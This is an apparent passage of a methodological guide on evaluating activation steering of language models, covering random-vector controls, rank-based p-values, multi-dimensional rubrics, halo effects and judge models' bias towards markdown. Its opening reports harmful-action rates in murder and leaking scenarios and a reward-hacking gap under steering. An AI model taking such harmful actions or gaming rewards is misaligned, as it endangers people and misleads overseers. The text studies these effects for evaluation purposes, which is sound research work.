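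In the comments on *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, one random vector had both kinds of result. The commenter who had separated the grader direction into parts also drew a Gaussian vector (one with normally distributed entries), scaled it to the length of the original, and added or subtracted each vector at two strengths. These are the results at the higher strength:

| Measure | Target, −0.3 | Target, +0.3 | Random, −0.3 | Random, +0.3 |
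|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder scenario, harmful rate | .14 | .84 | .54 | .36 |
| Leaking scenario, harmful rate | .34 | .92 | .94 | .48 |
| Reward-hacking gap | 5 | 32 | 17 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | .881 | .796 | .853 | .857 |

On reward hacking and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the random vector made almost no difference. In the leaking scenario it changed the harmful rate by 46 points, nearly as much as the target vector's 58 points and in the opposite direction. The commenter wrote that the random vector shifted the rates in both the leaking and murder scenarios by more than 40 points, but the gap for murder was only 18. The comment gives no untreated rates, so it does not show how far each push moved the model from its normal behaviour. Perhaps long tasks with many steps are more sensitive to a push, because an early change can alter everything that follows.

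The commenter judged the scenarios reliable only at the lower strength, 0.1. Even there, the target raised leaking by 16 points between the negative and positive pushes, while the random vector lowered it by 16. Every rate in the comment is a multiple of .02, which would fit 50 runs per condition, and chance alone could produce a 16-point gap with so few runs. The murder result is stronger, with a change of 34 points under the target and 6 under the random vector. The commenter warned that the work was "a bit rushed", and an AI model had written the code. This is tentative evidence from one random direction, but it does show that researchers can't assume a control is harmless on every measure after checking it on one.

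### Positive controls

A positive control is an intervention that should certainly produce the behaviour. Without one, a failure to find an effect is hard to interpret. If the invented team's target scores no higher for caution than the random directions, the steering may have failed, or the raters may be unable to recognise caution. The team can check which by telling the untreated model to answer as cautiously as a solicitor would. If the raters don't score those answers higher, the problem is in the rubric, the raters or the prompts.

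*From Geometry to Behavior* used an explicit request for an analogy in this role, which raised the combined score on Gemma-2-9B-IT to 4.54. The judge model could evidently detect analogies, and steering had achieved a little over half of what asking for one did. Fifteen human raters who did not know the conditions ranked answers from three models in the same order for analogy quality, with averages of 1.32, 3.16 and 3.80.

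A positive control should not be too easy to detect. An instruction to warn about everything might raise the caution score from 2 to 5, which any rater would notice. That would not show that the raters could detect the half-point rise the team hopes to find, so a milder instruction is a better test.

The team also needs a positive control for layout, in which the model gives its ordinary advice under headings and bullets. This should raise structure scores but not caution scores. If caution scores also rise, the raters are rewarding appearance. The team should check for this in a small trial before paying to score 6,060 answers.

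### How many random directions

The simplest way to compare a target with its random controls is to rank them. If m random directions produce m average scores for caution, and b of those are at least as high as the target's, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (m + 1).

If the target is no different from a random direction, it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first is 1/(m + 1). Adding one to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the target as a member of the group. Without this, a target that outperformed every control would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of controls could justify.

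The formula sets a floor on the p-value, however large the effect. With one random direction the floor is 1/2, because a target direction with no special effect still has an even chance of outscoring it. If none of the m sampled random directions matches the target, the share of all random directions that would match it could still be as high as 1 − .05^(1/m), the 95% upper confidence bound in the last column of the table.

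| Random directions (m) | Smallest possible p | Share of all directions that could still match the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | 95% |
| 9 | .10 | 28% |
| 19 | .05 | 15% |
| 99 | .01 | 3% |

Generating more answers per direction does not lower this floor. Jung and colleagues reported p-values below .001 for the target against the random direction at the two highest strengths. Those p-values come from comparing 100 stories written under one vector with 100 written under another, and they are sound evidence that these two vectors have different effects. But two random vectors would probably also differ if the researchers generated enough stories. Comparing the target with random directions in general requires a sample of random directions.

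With 19 random directions, the p-value reaches .05 only if the target outperforms all of them. If one matches it, the p-value rises to .10. With 99, as many as four can match the target and the p-value is still no higher than .05. If 2% of all random directions would match the target, the chance of a p-value of .05 or less is about 68% with 19 directions and 95% with 99. Testing several dimensions at once requires a stricter threshold for each, which is another reason to use more than 19.

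Jung and colleagues ran into such a floor in another part of their study, which tested how well activations predicted later events. They resampled their data 10,000 times per test, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/10,001, or about .0001. One group contained 1,300 tests, and after correction for multiple testing the most extreme result needed a p-value below .00004, so none of them could have been significant. They recognised this and did not treat the lack of significance as evidence of no effect. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the floor before they start.

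The ranking is fair only if the target and the random directions are treated alike. *From Geometry to Behavior* tried every layer on 100 development prompts, kept the best one, and reported results on 300 new prompts. The new prompts guard against a layer that did well by chance, but the chosen layer may still suit the target better than it suits a random vector. The strictest remedy is to search for the best layer and strength separately for each random direction. Fixing the layer and strength before testing any direction takes less compute. The team should also draw all its random directions in advance and keep every one, including any that produce gibberish, unless it applies the same exclusion rule to the target.

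A low p-value also applies only to the kind of control that produced it. A target that outperforms 99 Gaussian vectors is unlike a typical Gaussian vector, but a vector from an unrelated contrast, such as "top shelf" against "bottom shelf", might outperform them too. The team should therefore rank the target separately against each kind of control. Pooling 90 Gaussian vectors with nine unrelated contrasts would allow a p-value of .05 even if four of the nine contrasts matched the target's score. Unrelated contrasts take more work to write than random vectors take to generate, so a team may manage only about nine. With nine, the smallest possible p-value is .10, and showing all nine scores beside the target's is better than relying on a test.

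Researchers with a limited budget must divide it between directions and prompts. If the scores of single answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 after allowing for differences between prompts, an average over 60 prompts has a standard error of about 0.10, and an average over 10 prompts about 0.25. If the true effects of random directions differ by around 0.15, the noise with ten prompts would hide both those differences and a modest effect of the target. The invented evaluation therefore uses the same 60 prompts for all 99 random directions, which requires 5,940 answers. Using only 19 directions would reduce this to 1,140, but a single random direction with an unusually large effect could then push the p-value of a real effect above .05.

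## Writing a rubric with separate dimensions

A solicitor's advice differs from a friend's in several ways. If raters in the invented evaluation gave each of the 6,060 answers a single score, from 1 to 5, for how much it reads like a solicitor's advice, the team could not tell from a rise in that score which of those features had changed.

Averaging separate scores into one has the same drawback. Suppose untreated answers average 2 for structure, caution and legalism. A direction that raised structure to 4 and left the others unchanged would raise the combined average to 2.67. A direction that left structure unchanged and raised caution and legalism to 3 each would give the same average. Only the rise in caution and legalism would support the team's claim, so the team has to keep the three scores separate through to the final results.

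### How published evaluations divide the score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of steering two small Gemma models towards a named concept. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean, as in the analogy study:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

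or zero if any of the three is zero. A model that repeats the concept in broken sentences can therefore score nothing. This makes the overall score useful for choosing a steering strength. Wu and colleagues picked the best strength on half of their test instructions and reported results on the other half. But an answer with two scores of 2 and one of 1 gets 1.5 overall, whichever quality lost the point.

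*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three kinds of score, each from 0 to 4, and also varies how specific the target is. Some targets in its benchmark, SteerEval, specify only what to express, such as enthusiasm. Others specify how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest specify exact wording, such as "hooray". One method it tests, difference-in-means, builds its vector much as the invented team does. On personality targets with Gemma-2-9B, this method raised the concept score from 0.45 to 3.16 when the target specified what to express, and from 0.79 to 3.17 when it specified how to express it. For exact wording, the score was 0.05 both with and without steering.

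The invented claim is about what the advice says and how it says it, so its dimensions should be defined at those broader levels. If the definition of caution required particular phrases, the dimension would become a keyword tag again.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) also measured qualities that nobody asked the model to change. They had models rewrite texts and calculated reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length before and after, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They used formulas instead of a judge model so that a rater's mistakes would not be mistaken for the rewriting model's. They split the model's error into miscalibration and orthogonality. Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots the requested change, as a share of that change. Orthogonality is the share of the actual change that was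 in directions nobody requested.

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.6 with the same formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6. Difficulty rose by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = .33. Formality rose by 0.3, which makes the total distance moved √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.36 = .83.

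Real models did only a little better than this. Llama 3.3 70B had a median orthogonality of .718, the best in its family, and tended to make texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. Miscalibration improved with model size, but orthogonality hardly did. In the invented evaluation, structure is the quality most likely to change as a side effect, because of the solicitors' numbered points.

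### From a claim to a list of dimensions

The team's claim is about both caution and legalism, so each needs its own dimension. The team also scores structure to test the main rival explanation, which is that steering changes how the model arranges its answers. The fourth dimension is fluency, which the team scores to detect damaged text.

The team could also add politeness, warmth and many other dimensions, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, warns that every added dimension creates new ways for the scores to interfere with one another. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose judges use rubrics, requires each criterion to test exactly one aspect and to be scorable without reference to the others. A sensible rule is to add a dimension only if some result on it would change the conclusion. A program can measure length without raters.

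The team has to settle the dimensions before it reads any output from the evaluation, or it may unintentionally write the definitions to fit the steered answers. If those answers often included advice to keep receipts, the team might add "advises keeping records" to its definition of caution, which would bias the scores towards the target and against the random directions. The team can test the wording on untreated answers to spare prompts, then lock the rubric and record which dimensions it expects to rise.

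### Working definitions and anchors

These are working definitions for the invented evaluation, not a published standard. Structure is how much an answer's content is organized into distinct parts, regardless of markup. Caution is how much the answer warns, qualifies, withholds or defers. Legalism is how much it treats the matter as one of rules, liability and formal procedure. Fluency is how closely it reads like ordinary, correct language.

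Each dimension also needs anchors, which are descriptions or sample answers that define points on the scale. Raters give a 2 or a 4 to answers that fall between two anchors.

| Dimension | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Points run together, and the reader has to sort them | Some distinct parts, but some points stray or overlap | Every point belongs to a distinct part, in an order that is easy to follow |
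| Caution | Recommends a course of action with no warning or condition | Recommends a course of action, with a warning or condition that could change what the reader does | Advises against acting for now, withholds a recommendation or leaves the decision to someone else |
| Legalism | Treats the matter as purely practical or personal | Mentions a rule, a liability or a formal step alongside practical advice | Treats the whole matter as one of rights, duties, liability or procedure |
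| Fluency | Repetition, fragments or nonsense make the answer impossible to follow | Understandable, with obvious errors or repetition | Reads as ordinary, correct prose |

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives some evidence that written instructions matter. When small judge models had a rubric for marking exam answers, they gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without it, scores rose and the judges agreed less with one another. But nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained, which everyday advice doesn't have. Sample answers are the nearest substitute, so the team should write one for every anchor.

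The team first described structure as how much the layout organises an answer, which was too loose. "First write to the landlord, and if that fails, go to the deposit scheme" has two ordered parts and no markup. Answers A and B to the deposit question have the same words in the same order, so they should get the same score for structure even though B has bullets. Raters will find this hard while they can see the bullets, so the team can remove the markup before scoring structure and have a program count headings and bullets separately. The count and the score will still often rise together, because a model that writes headings usually sorts its content under them.

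To see the anchors in use, take a tenant who asks, "The boiler has been broken for a week. Can I stop paying rent until my landlord fixes it?" The model answers:

> I'd report the fault to your landlord in writing today and ask for a repair date. Landlords usually have a legal duty to keep the heating working. I wouldn't hold back rent, because you could fall into arrears and face eviction. If the date passes without a repair, you can contact the council's housing team. An electric heater will keep one room warm in the meantime.

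This answer gets 3 for structure. The steps come in order, but the warning about rent interrupts them, and the heater, which the tenant needs tonight, comes last. It also gets 3 for caution, because it tells the tenant to act today but adds a warning that should change what the tenant does about the rent. It gets 4 for legalism, because only the advice about the heater is purely practical and almost everything else concerns duties, arrears or official steps. It gets 5 for fluency. The rater should copy out the words that decided each score, so that the team can check later whether a phrase like "legal duty" has raised the caution scores.

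### Hard cases

Caution and legalism are easy to confuse. Suppose the model tells the tenant with the withheld deposit, "Your landlord is in breach of the tenancy agreement. File a claim tonight for the full deposit plus the statutory penalty. You will win." Almost every phrase is legal, but the advice is bold and has no caveats, so it scores 5 for legalism and 1 for caution. The model tells another user, who asked about a wobbly loft ladder, "Don't climb it again until a joiner has looked at the hinge. I can't tell from your description whether it will hold." This answer scores 5 for caution and 1 for legalism. Raters should practise on both answers before they start scoring.

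"See a solicitor" counts towards caution, because it defers to someone else, and towards legalism, because it treats the matter as a legal one, whereas "see a plumber" counts only towards caution. The two dimensions overlap by definition, so their scores would correlate somewhat even with perfect raters. Deposits, late parcels and a neighbour's tree all raise legal questions, so the team should include some prompts like the loft ladder, where a careful answer has no reason to mention the law.

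Stock disclaimers need their own rule. If incautious advice ends with "This is not legal advice", one rater might give it 1 for caution and another 3. The team could decide that a disclaimer adds at most one point if it would not change what the reader does.

Small hedges are harder, because judge models may miss them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made minimal edits to scientific claims and had seven judge models assess whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Three people had independently decided whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed. Removing a hedge should always have changed the judges' verdicts, but did so only 21% of the time. Changing the format, which should never have mattered, changed 2.9% of verdicts. The texts were short claims, and the format result rests on only 20 of them, so formatting may well affect judges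 more in longer answers with bold headings.

The team can run the same kind of check on its own rubric. It takes a few dozen answers, deletes the warnings from one copy of each and adds bullets to another. Caution scores should fall when the warnings are deleted and stay the same when bullets are added. The team needs both tests, because a judge that gave every answer a 3 would pass the bullet test. The edits need checking too. Chen and colleagues tried padding sentences with supposedly neutral filler such as "as is well known", and found that their annotators mostly read it as changing the claim.

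Damaged text can distort every other score, as the collapsed Gemma stories did in the pilot by Jung and colleagues. The team should report fluency as a separate score rather than multiply the other scores by it. A fluent answer can also be off-topic, so raters should have a box to tick for off-topic answers.

### When one impression colours every score

The halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality, or of the whole answer, influences the scores for other qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in human ratings in 1920. In the invented evaluation, a tidy layout could raise an answer's caution score as well as its structure score, so both qualities would appear to have changed when only structure had.

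A high correlation between two dimensions may mean that the rubric isn't separating them, but the qualities may also really go together. The team should calculate correlations within each condition. If the target direction raises both structure and caution, pooling its answers with the untreated ones would make the two scores correlate even if they didn't within either set.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from genuine relationships between dimensions. Twelve judge models scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies. Each judge's scores for different competencies had an average raw correlation of between .48 and .79, but good writers tend to do well on all five. Sunkavalli therefore predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted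 scores. Those correlations averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49.

A halo figure from one study can't serve as a benchmark for another. At first the judges seemed to show at least as much halo as trained human raters, but the two groups had scored different essays on different scales. When Sunkavalli had judges score the same essays as the people, on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. The human raters' figures were between .00 and .26 in one calculation and between .36 and .59 in the other.

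Scoring each dimension in a separate pass helps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used this as its main method because of the halo research. In an exploratory test by Sunkavalli, giving six cheaper judges one competency per call cut the median leftover correlation from .31 to .16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. A human rater can do the same by scoring a whole batch for caution, then scoring it again for legalism in a new order. Four passes over 6,060 answers make 24,240 judgements per rater, which is feasible for a judge model but hardly for a person. The bullets are still visible in separate passes, so layout can still affect the caution score directly.

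The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more thorough test in 1959. Researchers measure several traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in a table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. According to *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the test to ergonomics, two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method.

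Suppose people and a judge model both score the same untreated answers, with these correlations between them:

| | Judge: structure | Judge: caution | Judge: legalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: structure | .75 | .30 | .15 |
| People: caution | .20 | .50 | .40 |
| People: legalism | .10 | .35 | .70 |

Every figure on the diagonal is the highest in its row and column, which is encouraging. But the judge would still fail the test on caution if its caution scores correlated at .60 with its own structure scores, because they would then correlate more closely with those scores than with people's caution scores.

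*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required the correlation for the same trait to exceed the average of the other correlations in its row and column by more than .40. In the invented table, the margin is .56 for structure and .45 for legalism but only .19 for caution, so the team should revise the caution anchors or change the judge. The threshold is a convention, though, and some shortfall is expected because caution and legalism overlap by definition.

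The matrix cannot reveal a bias that both methods share. If people and the judge model both give answers with bullets extra points for caution, they will appear to agree about caution. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) relied mainly on human ratings of behaviour because judge models might share biases with the models they were rating. Using both people and a judge model is better than using two similar judges, but scoring edited answers with a known difference is a more direct test.

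### Evidence for simpler rubrics and for paired choices

Two recent studies seem to be evidence against scoring dimensions separately. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared judge models' grades with experts' grades. In the simplest method, a judge read one rubric and gave one grade. In another, a model broke the rubric into weighted subcriteria, and the judge's scores on these were combined into a grade. On answers to harmful requests, splitting the rubric raised GPT-4.1's average error from 9.8% of the scale to 23.5%. On school essays, its error barely changed, from 13.4% to 13.6%, while GPT-4o's rose from 11.9% to 15.5%.

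The experts in that study gave one overall grade, so the split scores had to be recombined to match it, using weights that Dev and colleagues tuned on synthetic answers. The extra error could have come from the judging of the parts, the weights or the choice of parts. A team that wants to find which dimension shifted never recombines its scores. Each dimension in the invented rubric also has one set of anchors and one score, which makes it quite close to RAND's simplest method. The result is a good reason not to split caution into a dozen weighted items for warnings, hedges and referrals, but it is much weaker evidence against scoring caution and structure separately.

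*JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026) compared rubric scores with paired choices, in which a rater picks the better of two answers. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for 30 legal tasks under prompts that called for excellent, good or intermediate quality, and practising lawyers assessed it. Their paired choices had an average rank correlation of .908 with the intended order, compared with .150 for their rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a paired choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

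That gap is very large, but the prompts set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to the same level at once. The experiment could therefore show which method better ranks overall quality, but not which better identifies a single quality that changed. The rubrics also listed points specific to each task instead of scoring those six qualities on scales, which may partly explain why they performed poorly. *JUDGMENTBENCH* concludes that rubrics remain valuable as an "analytical instrument", because a paired preference does not show why one answer won.

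Accuracy in grading still matters when the aim is to locate a shift, but some errors matter much more than others. If a rater is equally harsh in every condition, the harshness cancels when the team subtracts the random controls' average from the target's. Sunkavalli's judges differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, yet their correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56. The harshest judge's absolute scores would be inaccurate, but that judge might still measure a difference between conditions well. Errors that depend on layout do not cancel, and random error hides small shifts. Severity also varied with essay quality on some of the tests, so the team can't assume it is constant.

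### Scale length, paired scoring and "cannot tell"

The team can also use paired choices, in which raters compare two answers on one dimension, such as which is more cautious. If raters compare every steered answer with the untreated answer to the same prompt, each of the 100 steered conditions gets a win rate, and the team can rank the target among the random directions by that rate. This takes 6,000 comparisons per dimension. A choice does not record the size of the difference, so one extra hedge and an outright refusal both count as a single win. Scores from 1 to 5 are therefore better for the main analysis, and paired choices are a useful addition on any dimension where the team expects a shift too small for the scale to detect.

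On a short scale, many real changes are too small to alter an answer's score. Wu and colleagues used three points and Xu and colleagues used five. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters would have to choose between scores that no anchor distinguishes. A five-point scale can still record an average rise of half a point if about half of the answers move up by one. The mild positive control, in which the team instructs the model to be slightly more careful, shows whether the scale is fine enough to detect a small change. The small trial should also show whether scores bunch at one end. For example, if nearly all untreated answers get 1 for legalism, the scale cannot show that an intervention lowers it.

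Raters also need a "cannot tell" option, separate from the middle score. Gibberish should be marked "cannot tell" for caution, because a 3 means that the answer contains a real warning. A one-line refusal earns a 5 for caution but should be marked "cannot tell" for structure, because it has no parts to arrange. The team should count these entries in every condition, because excluding them from the averages can introduce bias. If raters could not score 12 of the target's 60 answers for caution and the other 48 averaged 3.0, the average for all 60 could be anywhere from 2.6, if all 12 deserved a 1, to 3.4, if all 12 deserved a 5.

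## Removing formatting from the comparison

Raters who score caution in a separate pass still see the bullet points. Layout is easy to change and often the first difference a reader notices, so it can sway their scores even when the advice is the same. The remedy is to score the same answers again with the formatting removed.

### Steering the layout by itself

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built steering vectors for output format and length. They found each direction, u, by contrastive activation addition, from pairs of requests such as one for facts about Lionel Messi with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. For formats, they set the strength afresh at each token:

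c = z̄ − x·u.

Here x·u is how far the current activations point along u, and z̄ is the average of x·u over requests that contain the instruction. The push therefore brings the activations to the level along u that they would normally have if the user had asked for the format.

Researchers tested steering vectors on four small models with 163 prompts about format, including bullet lists, highlighted text, lower case and the language of the answer. Without the written instruction, the models met the requirement by chance about 10% of the time. Steering raised this to about 30%. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the answers still addressed the original request, and quality dropped only slightly. A vector can therefore change how an answer looks while keeping most of its usefulness.

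Stolfo and colleagues also looked at which tokens each vector made more likely. For the bullet-list vector, the top tokens were asterisks and bullet characters. The invented team can run the same check on its solicitor direction before generating any answers. If the top tokens are asterisks and list numbers, the direction encodes formatting. Their absence would not rule formatting out, because later layers can turn the direction into formatting in ways this check misses.

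### How far layout sways judge models

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured the effect of layout on five judge models. A model wrote answers to 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation that uses characters such as asterisks to mark headings, lists and bold type. Each judge compared the two versions in both orders and could choose either one or call a tie. Since the content was the same, an unbiased judge should have called a tie every time. The signed bias score is

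b = P(judge prefers markdown) − P(judge prefers prose).

A judge that chose markdown in 80 of 100 comparisons, prose in 10 and a tie in 10 would score +0.70. For 30 of the pairs, Soumik and one other person also said which version they would rather read and use.

| Rater | Signed bias score, all 50 pairs | Share choosing markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
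| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | – | 57% |

The human check matters because markdown might be easier to read, in which case a judge would be right to prefer it. The two people preferred markdown only slightly, 57% of the time, and agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik puts the margin of error on the 57% at about 13 points. Even at the top of that range, about 70%, the human figure would be far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% but only just below Llama's 73%.

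The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in all 20 comparisons on mathematics, while on creative writing Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). The five subjects did not include everyday advice, and the judges were asked to choose the better answer, not the more cautious one. The study is therefore good evidence that layout can sway a judge, but its figures are little help in estimating how many points a bullet list adds to a caution score.

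*Judging the Judges* is less dependable on length. It states in one passage that all the judges preferred the shorter version when the longer one was mostly filler, but in its detailed results three of the five preferred the longer version. The five scores range from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4 to +0.44 for Llama. The passage is probably left over from an earlier calculation that mixed up length and position. The markdown scores average over both orders, so this mistake should not affect them, but an independent replication would be welcome.

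Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025 on models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may well behave differently. Recent audits mostly don't settle whether they do. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict (below .011 for every judge), but they did not test layout. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others, for nine biases, but not for formatting bias. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports sensitivity to formatting, but in an older model, QwQ-32B. Chen and colleagues, whose tests included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, found that format edits changed only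 2.9% of verdicts, but they used short claims. A team that uses a newer judge should measure its sensitivity to layout rather than assume it has gone.

Some rubrics tell the judge to disregard layout. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judges that decorative formatting alone does not justify a higher score, and *PReMISE* (2026) offers a clause against rewarding bullets or headings that add no meaning. Such a clause is easy to add, but a judge may not obey it. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the two answers. All eight of their typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text, still changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places. The language-model judges of 2026 rarely did. When Soumik asked judges to reason step by step, the markdown score fell only from +0.76 to +0.60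 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Removing bullets before scoring is safer, because the judge then cannot reward them.

### When steering breaks the answer format

A change in formatting can also corrupt scores that a program reads from the text. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a pattern in human gambling, in which people take more risk after a loss on a bet that is still open and less after one they have settled. They found a direction in Gemma 3 4B's activations that distinguished open from settled outcomes, then steered along it on 648 prompts about casinos and investments. The model had to reply with exactly two whole numbers, a wager from 1 to 1,000 francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5.

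Many steered answers left out a number or added text that made the reply ambiguous. At a strength of −50, 222 of the 648 answers did not contain exactly two numbers. If steering made a model number its replies, it might write "1. Wager: 200. 2. Risk: 3." A program that takes the first number as the wager and the last as the risk preference would then record a wager of 1 franc instead of 200, so a change in formatting would look like extreme caution.

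Walsh and Barkett therefore repeated their analysis using only replies with exactly two numbers. At −50, the average rise in the wager shrank from 11.80 francs to 7.22. The median change was zero in both analyses, and pushing the opposite way did not have the opposite effect, so they concluded that the direction did not reliably control risk-taking.

Discarding malformed replies can distort the comparison too, because the replies that remain may be the ones that steering affected least. It can also change the mix of prompts. At −50, the model broke the format on 106 of 216 prompts written by a Sonnet model but on only 46 of 216 written by GPT-5.4. A team should count these failures in every condition, as it does the "cannot tell" entries, and should also count the judge replies that its program cannot read. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) recorded 35 such judge replies and counted them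 in the category that could not inflate its main result.

### Stripping by fixed rules

Stripped text is an answer with its formatting removed and its wording kept. A short program can produce it with rules like these:

| Markup | Rule |
|---|---|
| Headings | Delete the marks and keep the words as a sentence |
| Bold and italics | Delete the marks and keep the words |
| Bullets and list numbers | Delete the marker and add a full stop if the item has no end punctuation |
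| Tables | Write out each row, with the column heading before each cell |
| Emoji | Replace with the standard name, so that a warning triangle becomes "warning sign" |
| Line breaks | Replace with a single space |

The program keeps the words of headings because a heading such as "Don't sign yet" is advice. It keeps the text in its original order because reordering can change a judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. When Chen and colleagues reordered clauses without changing the claim, 8.4% of verdicts changed, nearly three times the rate for format edits, though both figures are based on about 20 sentences.

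Take an invented answer from the target condition to a question about a neighbour's overhanging tree:

```
**Cutting the branches**

You can usually cut branches back to the boundary. Before you start:

1. **Tell your neighbour** which branches you plan to cut
2. **Check with the council** that no preservation order protects the tree
3. **Stop at the boundary**, even if the tree looks lopsided

**Warning:** cutting a protected tree can lead to a fine.
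```

After stripping, it reads:

> You can usually cut branches back to the boundary, but no further, even if the tree looks lopsided. Before you start, you should tell your neighbour which branches you plan to cut and check with the council that no preservation order protects the tree, because cutting a protected tree can lead to a fine.

Both versions recommend cutting and add a check that could change what the reader does, so both should get a 3 for caution. If raters give the first a 4 and the second a 3, the extra point came from the layout.

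The stripped answers are stiff, but smoothing them would change their words and remove a useful check. If stripping follows fixed rules, a program can compare the words before and after and flag any difference other than the column headings and emoji names that the rules add. The team should strip the answers in all 101 conditions the same way and score fluency on the raw text, since stripping will leave heavily formatted answers stiffer than plain ones.

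### Why not ask a model to rewrite the answers

A language model could turn the list about the tree into a paragraph, but it could also change how cautious the advice sounds, which is part of what the team wants to measure. It might shorten "You can usually cut branches" to "You can cut branches", or add a polite "you may wish to" that wasn't in the original.

Models asked to change only the surface of a text often change its content too. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a benchmark in which GPT-4 added rich formatting to existing answers, and points out that the rewrites can also rephrase or expand them, so a judge that preferred those versions might have been rewarding the extra content. In Chen and colleagues' study, a model also wrote the filler that altered the claims. Revising the model's instructions three times did not solve the problem, but a program that checked each rewrite against a fixed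 list of phrases cut the share of altered claims from 67.4% to 10.9%.

A rewrite could pass any check on numbers and length and still lose the hedging that a caution score depends on. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had a model shorten texts while keeping every number and technical claim, and in the typical text all the numbers survived. In a separate test, the model removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis while keeping the length at 98% of the original. If a team must use a model for rewriting, perhaps for complicated tables, people should compare the hedges and warnings before and after in a sample from every condition.

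### Scoring raw and stripped text

The team scores every answer for caution and legalism twice, once raw and once stripped of formatting. The two versions should be scored in separate passes, because a rater who sees them together will tend to repeat the first score. Separate calls are enough for a judge model, but a person should see only one version of each answer or wait some weeks between them. The team scores structure only on the stripped text and fluency only on the raw text, which makes six passes instead of four, or 36,360 judgements in all.

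*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a definition of scoring bias that fits this comparison. If T is a change that affects only the surface of an answer x, and s is the judge's score, an unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)].

Removing formatting should not change the average score. Individual scores will still vary because judges are not perfectly consistent, so the team should also score a sample of raw answers twice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* included unedited texts for this reason, and the differences under study reappeared in them almost unchanged (r = .93).

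Suppose the target condition averages 3.1 for caution on raw text and 2.7 on stripped text, while the random controls average 2.3 and 2.2. The target's advantage is 0.8 with formatting and 0.5 without it, so 0.3 of the advantage depended on formatting. The team then uses the stripped scores to rank the target against its 99 random directions again, and bases its claim on that ranking. If the advantage had disappeared, the most likely conclusion would be that steering changed the layout and raters gave higher caution scores because of it.

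A partial fall like this one could also occur because raters overlook a warning in a dense paragraph that they would have noticed in a list. The raw score would then be the more accurate of the two, because stripping the formatting would have hidden some real caution.

### Putting the target's layout on untreated answers

The team can separate these explanations by adding formatting to the untreated answers. For each of the 60 prompts, a program counts the headings, list items and bold phrases in the target's answer and gives the untreated answer the same number of each, or the same number per hundred words if the lengths differ a lot. It starts new list items only at sentence breaks. It bolds the opening words of each item, because bolding a word like "risk" would change what the answer emphasises. It takes the wording of headings from the user's question so that they add no advice.

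Asking the model to give its ordinary advice under headings, as in the positive control for layout, is less exact, because the model may change the advice while it formats. Here the advice stays the same by construction. Together with the stripped text, the new answers fill in a table of average caution scores, again with invented figures:

| | Plain text | Target's layout |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated wording | 2.2 | 2.5 |
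| Target wording | 2.7 | 3.1 |

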